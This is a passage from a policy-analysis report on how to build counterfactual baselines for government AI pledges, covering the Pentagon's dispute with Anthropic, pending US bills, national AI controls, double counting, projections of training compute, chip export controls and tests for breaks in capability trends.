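State ownership would give governments the most control, but it is the least tried of the seven at the frontier. Belfield describes a partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs with companies, and warns that building such institutions could take years or decades. Public compute is a more modest form of state ownership. It can give universities and safety researchers machines they could not otherwise afford, but it has little influence on how the largest developers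 use their own.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government appears to have strong influence over AI firms through procurement, because its military is a large customer. The strength of that influence can depend heavily on the courts, as the military's dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

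In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other version, which rested on a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

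An analyst should therefore record each lever, the particular law behind it, and what it can achieve. The Pentagon can push a supplier's products out of defence work by designating the supplier a risk, but that does not oblige the supplier to offer a model on the Pentagon's terms. If the United States had pledged that its forces would have unrestricted use of every leading American model, the designation would have moved it further from fulfilling that pledge.

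### The three bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would give the federal government much firmer control. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is looser and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also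 let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of these was law in early December 2026, and Congress's recent record on AI bills is poor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. The original FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors, including Representative Jay Obernolte (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, July 2026), but he has not formally joined the new version.

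The bills count as announced intentions, so the central baseline should leave them out. They are also a poor basis for any pledge with a near deadline. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

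Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, developers already seek the government's agreement before releasing advanced models, and an analyst who reads only the statutes will underestimate the government's control. Informal pressure leaves few dated records, so it is hard to include in a baseline, and a government could easily exaggerate it later.

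### The same pledge in different countries

The United States has the most developers to regulate and, so far, the least settled federal law. California and New York have gone further by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But legislators in both states dropped mandatory outside evaluations from the final versions, according to CSIS, and developers need only disclose whether they use them. A federal pledge that only restated these duties would add little.

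China has several frontier developers and is extending its control over what they send abroad. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public, which a government could hardly recall. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Beijing could thus credibly pledge to license future deployments abroad, but not to prevent foreigners from obtaining models that are already published.

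The European Union has fewer frontier developers, but it controls access to a large market. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, and that this threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The EU can therefore pledge that models sold in Europe will meet certain conditions. It has far less control over whether companies train models in Europe or offer them there.

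Britain has an AI testing institute but still no dedicated AI law. The government can promise to have testers ready, but how many models they get to test before release depends largely on whether developers agree.

A country with no frontier developer can still choose what its government buys, fund a safety institute and decide which data centres to permit. But it has almost no say over what frontier developers do, and may not control its own access to their models. If such a country had pledged in May 2026 that its hospitals would use Mythos by the end of June, the American directive would have prevented it from keeping the pledge.

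### Can a government answer for its firms?

One view is that government pledges about private AI development are empty, because a minister can predict that companies will do what they already plan to do and present the prediction as a promise. India's $200 billion investment figure was openly a forecast, but governments can reword forecasts as pledges. The view is most persuasive when a government has said that it does not want to compel companies. In September 2026 the White House published an executive order alongside a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

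The opposing view is that a state that could legislate and chooses not to should be held responsible for what its firms do. It draws on the example of emissions, where states make national pledges even though private firms own power stations and steelworks. Those pledges are treated as more than predictions because a state can tax or ban what its firms do. The small number of frontier developers strengthens the comparison, since a government that can regulate millions of cars can presumably regulate six AI companies.

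The second view is right about power but claims too much about results.

 

Even for emissions, the ICJ asks states for best efforts, not a guarantee. AI outcomes are harder to guarantee because governments can limit training compute more easily than they can control what people care about most, which is how capable and safe models are. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. Safety is even harder to guarantee. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe. A state with the right laws can answer for how much compute its firms use and whether they test their models, but much less for how capable or safe those models turn out to be.

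The baseline depends more on whether the government would have used a power without the pledge than on whether it had that power. If ministers had the power for years but used it only because of the pledge, all of the resulting change in firms' behaviour counts as the pledge's additional effect.

### Counting the same act twice

Double counting happens when two parties each claim full credit for one act. It is a particular risk with AI because firms and governments often announce their promises together, as in the September accord between Trump and six AI firms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the government's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of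 the accord's goals on 3 December, though the accord remains nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the six firms as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

Suppose each of the six firms hires one auditor, and two of them would have done so without the accord. The accord has then added four auditors. If the firms report those four as the effect of their promises, and the White House reports the same four as the effect of its policy, a reader who adds the reports together will count eight. If both report all six hires instead, the reader will count twelve.

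State law could be a third reason for firms to hire outside auditors. CSIS lists an Illinois bill, S.B. 315, as recently approved and says it requires outside audits. If the bill would have forced some of the firms to hire auditors by the same date, those hires belong in the accord's baseline. If its duties start later, the accord may only have made the hires happen sooner, in which case its effect is the extra months of auditing.

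An analyst can avoid double counting by listing each act once, with the firm, the date and everyone who claims it, and then calculating a single effect for all the promises together. States must also avoid double counting when they account for their targets under the Paris Agreement. Dividing the credit between a firm and its government is a separate step that requires evidence of who acted first. If the firm signed a contract with an auditor before the talks began, for example, that would suggest the firm did. Without such evidence, it is better to report a joint effect than to invent a share for each.

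### A rule for sorting pledges

Before building a baseline, the analyst can sort each pledge by the strongest form of control the government has on the freeze date. The Manchester Compact and the policies around it include an example of each form.

| Degree of control | Test | Example | What the baseline must forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | The government does it itself | Hiring testers for the AI Security Institute | Government budgets and plans |
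| Compels | A power in force lets it order firms to act before the deadline | Reports of serious cyber-attacks, if Parliament has passed the bill by then | What firms would do without an order, and whether ministers would have given one anyway |
| Influences | It can offer money or access, or apply pressure, but firms may refuse | Placing outside experts inside American companies | Firms' own plans, and the support they would have received anyway |
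| Predicts | It has no lever likely to change the outcome noticeably | Greater public trust in AI | The existing trend and its outside causes |

A pledge that mixes several kinds of promise must first be split into its parts. "Britain will hire 50 testers and they will examine every frontier model" combines an act (hiring the testers) with an attempt at influence (examining every model), and the government should not get credit for the examinations just because it hired the testers. A power that exists only in a draft bill does not count as compulsion. Neither does a power the government has publicly ruled out using, unless the pledge later leads it to reverse that decision.

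For a pledge in the "predicts" row, the analyst should assume no additional effect unless the government produces evidence of one. The American auditors belong under "influences" because the accord is nonbinding and any of the six firms could refuse. The baseline for the auditors is therefore a forecast of the firms' hiring decisions, taking into account the Illinois law for any firm it covers.

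## Projecting training compute forward

If a government promises to test every large AI model, or to keep models below a certain size, the baseline depends on how large the models would have been without the promise. The usual measure of size is training compute, which has grown at a fairly steady rate for years, so an analyst can start by extending that trend.

### Choosing which models to follow

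The simplest series is the largest training run to date, which *Frontier training compute* (Poleg) plots as a running maximum, a line that rises only when a new model breaks the record. This series suits a pledge to cap the biggest model, but it depends on very few data points. One bad estimate for a record-holder can distort the line for a year, and a slowdown at first looks like an ordinary wait for the next record.

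Following the five largest models gives more data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database is behind many of the figures in this field, counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, dated November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020.

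Training compute has grown more slowly in a broader series. Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010, which is 85-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. The exact cut-off among the largest models matters less. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found no statistically significant difference between the trends for the top 5, top 10 and top 15. The top five are a good choice for most pledges about frontier models, as long as the analyst names the series before seeing which one makes the pledge look better.

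### Fitting and extending the line

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary chart. If the analyst takes logarithms, the curve becomes a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + bt

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. The yearly growth factor is 10^b. Suppose one model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another, a year later, used 10^26. The base-10 logarithms of these figures are 25.3 and 26.0, so the slope is 0.7 and the yearly growth factor is 10^0.7, or about 5. With dozens of models, the points don't all fall on one line, so the analyst chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to them.

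The projection starts from the largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute grows fivefold each year, it will increase 125-fold in three years, so the baseline for the largest run in July 2028 is about 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

The last step is to attach an interval. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the yearly growth factor runs from 4 to 6. One way to calculate such an interval is bootstrapping. The analyst draws a new sample from the list of models, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. After several hundred rounds, the middle 90 per cent of the growth factors form the interval. It looks narrow, but the error compounds:

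| Years ahead | Growth at 4× a year | Growth at 5× a year | Growth at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 216 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 7,776 |

The top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom after one year, 3.4 times after three years, and 7.6 times after five. In the Grok 4 example, the range for July 2028 is about 3 × 10^28 to 11 × 10^28 FLOP. A pledge that halved the largest training run would only bring it down to the bottom edge of that range, so an analyst comparing the outcome with this baseline could easily miss an effect that large. The range covers only uncertainty about the trend. Individual models scatter around the trend line, so a forecast for any single model needs a wider interval.

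### Whether the line will continue

The bootstrap shows how much the slope would differ if developers had released a somewhat different set of models. It uses only past models, so it does not account for a future shortage of chips or money. An analyst who publishes the range of 64 to 216 assumes that growth will stay on one straight line.

If training compute grows 5-fold for one more year and then 2.5-fold in each of the next two, it will have risen 31-fold after three years, less than half the bottom of the range. The slower rate is roughly how fast sales of AI computing power now grow. If the analyst gives this scenario a 30 per cent chance, the 90 per cent interval has to reach down to 31-fold.

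Epoch AI recommended in 2024 that forecasters start from the recent trend, which was growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year, and then adjust for bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue until 2030. It lists the most likely causes of a change in the trend as investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. The baseline excludes any regulation that the pledge would bring.

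### Which sources of growth can run out

Developers increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Using data from 2018 onwards, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Together these imply that training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, slightly below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack different pieces of data. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

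Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer runs have the clearest limit. A developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can train for longer by starting earlier, but this commits it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of d years achieves an amount of useful training proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is greatest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35 times. Combined, that is a 4.05-fold improvement per year, so g is ln(4.05), or about 1.4, and the best run length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

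Given the uncertainty in those inputs, the limit could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029, so they may have reached it already. Epoch AI more recently estimated that training time grows 1.4 times a year. If it stopped growing, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and compute would grow 46-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. The limit is a reason to include a slower scenario, but developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

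How fast the leading developers can add chips depends on their money and on how much of the world's supply they already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 per cent. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If the two leaders start with a fifth of the world's compute and these rates apply to them, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world total.

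Better chips should continue to add to training compute, although unevenly. Performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, but it barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A baseline for a single year could be well off just because of where that year falls between chip generations.

For the next two years, the analyst can check the trend against data centre construction. Data centres that draw a gigawatt of power take about two years to build, so most of the largest sites that could be running in late 2028 should be visible in permits or satellite images by the end of 2026. If the trend requires far more capacity than those sites can supply, the analyst should base the projection on the sites' capacity instead.

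### From a world trend to a national one

A national baseline needs a rule for assigning compute to countries. Analysts assign it by where the data centre is, who owns the chips, or where the developer using them is based. For example, the American company Oracle runs a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, for the Chinese company ByteDance. The cluster counts as Malaysian by location, Chinese by developer, and American by owner if Oracle owns the chips.

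The United States hosts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China hosts about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave 75 and 15 per cent, but it covered only large clusters. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), not counting smuggled chips or any they rent abroad.

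ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese firms have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100-equivalents), with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Legal imports account for about 460,000 of these, smuggled chips for 450,000, Chinese-made chips for 900,000 and remotely rented chips for about a million. The world total was around 20 million, so Chinese firms have access to about 14 per cent of it. Without the rented chips, the share is 9 per cent, close to Epoch AI's figure for the share located in China.

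| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | 72% | About 10% |
| Owner of the chips | Over 70%, from five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Home of the developer or other user | No matching estimate | About 14% |

The United States ranks first whether compute is counted by location or by owner, but the order below it changes. Countries other than the United States and China together host about 18 per cent of compute, well ahead of China, though their developers account for almost no training compute at the frontier. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, splitting joint models equally between countries, and finds that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of it.

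Counting sites instead of computing power changes which region ranks first. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes an Oxford University census of large public cloud providers, which found 27 clusters of AI data centres in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Such a count is a poor guide to capacity because a small European site counts the same as a vast American one.

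The choice between the location rule and the developer rule should depend on how the government can act. International law lets a state regulate activity on its territory and the conduct of its own companies abroad. The location rule therefore suits a pledge about building permits, and the developer rule suits a pledge about what a country's developers will report. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but their share by investment value was 48 per cent, and 56 per cent among projects with a reported AI use. A government that counts every data centre on its soil as national compute may therefore be including machines that the United States can also regulate. These figures are rough, since more than half of the projects had no identified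 operator and the data stop in 2024.

Once the rule is fixed, a country's total is the world total multiplied by its share, so the share needs a forecast too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* bases its forecast of shares partly on announced projects. It adds up almost 24 gigawatts of plans in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea, and assumes that the world outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 per cent of compute by the end of the decade. It also uses Epoch AI's database of owners to put China's current share at 11 per cent measured in gigawatts, but the same database gives about 5 per cent measured in computing power. Chinese chips presumably do less work per watt, so an analyst should not mix the two units.

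Multiplying by a country's share can estimate its total compute but not the size of its largest training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can concentrate its chips on a few priority projects and still train competitive models. A smaller total mainly limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can offer those models.

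### China without export controls

The United States announced controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The best-developed national counterfactual in this field comes from analysts' attempts to estimate how much compute China would have had without the controls. As with a pledge of restraint, the effect of the controls is B − A.

Extending China's old share of the market probably gives too high an estimate of its compute. China once made up as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue, but by early 2024 its share had dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage (Fortune, 2024). A quarter of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would be 5 million, compared with the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. But a quarter was the peak, and American demand rose so steeply after ChatGPT launched that China's share would have fallen even without export controls.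 Google also keeps or rents out most of its own chips instead of selling them.

Prices can also be used to estimate how much compute Chinese companies would have bought without sanctions. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs them around 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions. At the lower price, the same money would have bought 1.6 times as much, or 4.5 million instead of 2.8 million. This could be too low, since they might have spent more if compute had been cheaper.

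The two results are close, but this is weak support for either because the actual level is so uncertain. The market-share approach implies that controls reduce China's access by only 200,000 H100-equivalents if it has 4.8 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range, but by 3.2 million if it has 1.8 million. Smuggling is one of the main unknowns. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 450,000, while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

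The choice of rule also matters here. If the controls led Chinese firms to rent chips in Malaysia instead of installing them at home, they reduced the compute located in China by more than they reduced the compute available to Chinese firms.

The loss is much larger if the counterfactual starts earlier. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) starts in 2018, when Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Without that pressure, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first machine in 2019. The article concludes that SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only Taiwan's TSMC. An analyst who moves the freeze date from 2022 to 2018 therefore counts SMIC's weakness as an effect of American policy instead of taking it as given.

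Critics of the controls think they backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry sooner. If so, the baseline should contain fewer Chinese chips, and the net effect of the controls is smaller. An Asia Society article argues that these critics overstate how quickly and how well China is replacing foreign chips, and production estimates support the article. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that even if Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, made two million chips in 2026, their combined computing power would be only 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects less than 4 per cent, because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that the controls make worse.

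The critics have a point about double counting. Before the controls, Nvidia held 90 per cent of China's AI compute market, according to Epoch AI. Without the controls, many Chinese buyers would have chosen Nvidia over Huawei, so an analyst can't simply add the lost Nvidia sales to all the compute China has now.

Forecasts of future controls avoid some of these problems by comparing two policies. The Institute for Progress estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and no chips were smuggled, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If it allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A chip, the ratio would be under 4. Both ratios cover only new chips in one year, so they show how sensitive China's growth is to the policy but don't measure its total compute.

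### How many models will pass the thresholds

The number of models above a fixed threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, rises quickly because frontier training compute keeps growing. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, compute increases tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold that only the largest model reaches today will be a tenth of the largest model's training compute by the spring of 2028.

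Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It first projects the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then samples the training compute of other models, assuming that they will be distributed below the largest in roughly the historical pattern. The first model above the threshold was Grok 3, in February 2025. The median forecast was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment levelled off, there would be about 10 and 61 by those dates, and if it boomed, 80 and 528.

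For the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* expects between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

A pledge to test "every model above 10^26 FLOP" could therefore require 61 tests by 2030 in the low scenario or 528 in the high one. An institute that could fund 60 tests would cover nearly all the models in the first case and about a ninth in the second. A baseline for such a pledge should forecast both the number and the share of models that would be tested without it.

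Forecasters also count models differently from regulators. Epoch AI includes only notable models and treats a model and its later refinements as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count once because the company built R1 by further training V3. If a law treats each version as a new model, the count under that law will be higher.

### What the compute figures miss

Leading developers now rarely disclose how much compute they use, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. If the fivefold annual trend had continued, some developer should have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, a year after Grok 4. Yet after that date, Epoch AI's list of key findings still had Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped publishing the figures, and the public data are not enough to tell which.

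Researchers estimate some missing compute figures from indirect evidence. To find models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on tests as those known to exceed it, then estimated their compute. This is a reasonable way to list candidates, but when a compute estimate relies on test scores, better algorithms can be mistaken for extra compute. Analysts also can't use such an estimate to show that compute improves scores. The latest months of any series are provisional too, because Epoch AI revises its estimates and adds models late.

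Nearly all of a model's training compute once went to learning to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Few publish how much compute this takes. A developer could put a lot of compute into further training of an existing model without starting a new run, and a series that counts only new runs would leave that compute out. The analyst should state whether the baseline includes this later training and use the same definition when checking the outcome.

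National chip totals have a different weakness, because most AI compute is not used to develop frontier models. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it uses many of those chips to choose which advertisements and posts users see. A country's total could double because its companies recommend more videos, with no change in its frontier training.

### Compute, capability and safety

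Training compute is only a rough indicator of capability, and the relationship changes as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 should be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is 2 to 6 times a year, so the two-year multiple could be anywhere from 4 to 36.

China's experience also shows how loosely compute and model quality are connected. The controls almost certainly reduced China's compute, but AI Frontiers judged in July 2025 that they had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. An analyst who measured only chips would therefore report a large effect that hardly shows up in test scores.

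Compute is a much weaker guide to safety. Two developers could each train a model with 10^27 FLOP and have identical entries in the compute series, even if one spent months on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously) and the other released its model untested. Compute is still relevant to safety because a larger model may be able to do more harm, and a compute forecast helps an AI safety institute plan how many models it will need to test.

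## Handling breaks in the trend

A forecast that extends a past growth rate fails when the trend breaks. Several of the quantities behind AI pledges have had trend breaks since 2023, not all in the same direction.

### Capabilities sped up while chip sales slowed

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. An analyst who had extended the lower rate from that month would have projected a gain of 12 points over two years instead of 28, leaving the baseline 16 points too low. For comparison, 20 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130, from OpenAI's GPT-5, which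 was released a little over a year later and scores 150.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined this index and three other measures, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted the data best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The 16 points cover only the change in slope, so the one-off jump could make the shortfall larger. The three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers. On the fourth, a set of coding tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, progress continued at its old rate, but only about a year of data predates reasoning models.

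Growth in AI chip sales slowed after 2023. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A baseline that extended the 2023 rate for two years would have projected 36-fold growth. At 2.5-fold a year, growth over two years is about 6-fold, so the baseline would have been nearly six times too high.

A single average rate can hide such a break. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's data, put growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1). Sales since 2024 have grown by less than 2.7 times a year. The comparison is inexact because the older figure seems to describe total capacity rather than quarterly sales, but either way, an average that includes 2023 is a poor guide to 2027. Growth may have slowed again since, though Epoch AI says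 the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. Its researchers saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions.

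The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

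Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

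Both findings can be right. Each company is measured against its own past, on its own index, so Anthropic could double its pace and still be no faster than Google DeepMind. The two indices may also contain different tests. A finding of "no significant speed-up" can also mean that the data are too sparse to show one. If Google's estimate were as uncertain as METR's, nobody could distinguish progress at 1.2 times the old rate from no change.

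The trend at Google may also be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A chief executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index, and frequent releases are not by themselves evidence of faster progress. But an analyst who had used the October finding as the baseline for all of 2027 should now at least add a faster scenario.

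### The length of tasks that AI can do

METR's best-known series tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records their times. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

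The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. The latest published figure, from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is about four months, but it is for the series before METR revised it in November 2026.

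Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about 20 hours after two years, while a four-month doubling time gives about 117. METR could not have reliably checked either forecast with the tasks it had in the spring of 2026. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November revision, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. New tasks can create a break that is only in the measurement, so the analyst should score some of the same models on both sets of tasks before joining the two series.

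Even when the tasks stay the same, an uneven scale can make a steady trend appear to break. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would appear to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so any claim of acceleration depends on the scale.

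Progress on the benchmark may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is partly definitional, because METR's tasks are self-contained and real work rarely is. The baseline for a pledge about jobs or productivity should use workplace data.

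### How to test for a break

The simplest tool is a piecewise fit, which draws one straight line up to a certain date and another after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst needs a penalty for the extra freedom. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, SSE is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of estimated quantities. The analyst keeps the version with the lower BIC. A single line needs a starting level and a slope. A broken line also needs the date of the break, the size of any jump and the new slope. With 20 models, the broken line has the lower BIC only if its SSE is more than 36 per cent below that of the single line.

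If the analyst already has a reason to suspect a break at a particular date, such as the release of the first reasoning models, they test whether the slope changed by more than chance would explain. The usual threshold is a change of about two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated slope. If the analyst has no date in mind, they test every plausible date and keep the largest result. Testing many dates makes a large change more likely to appear by chance, so the threshold has to rise to about three standard errors.

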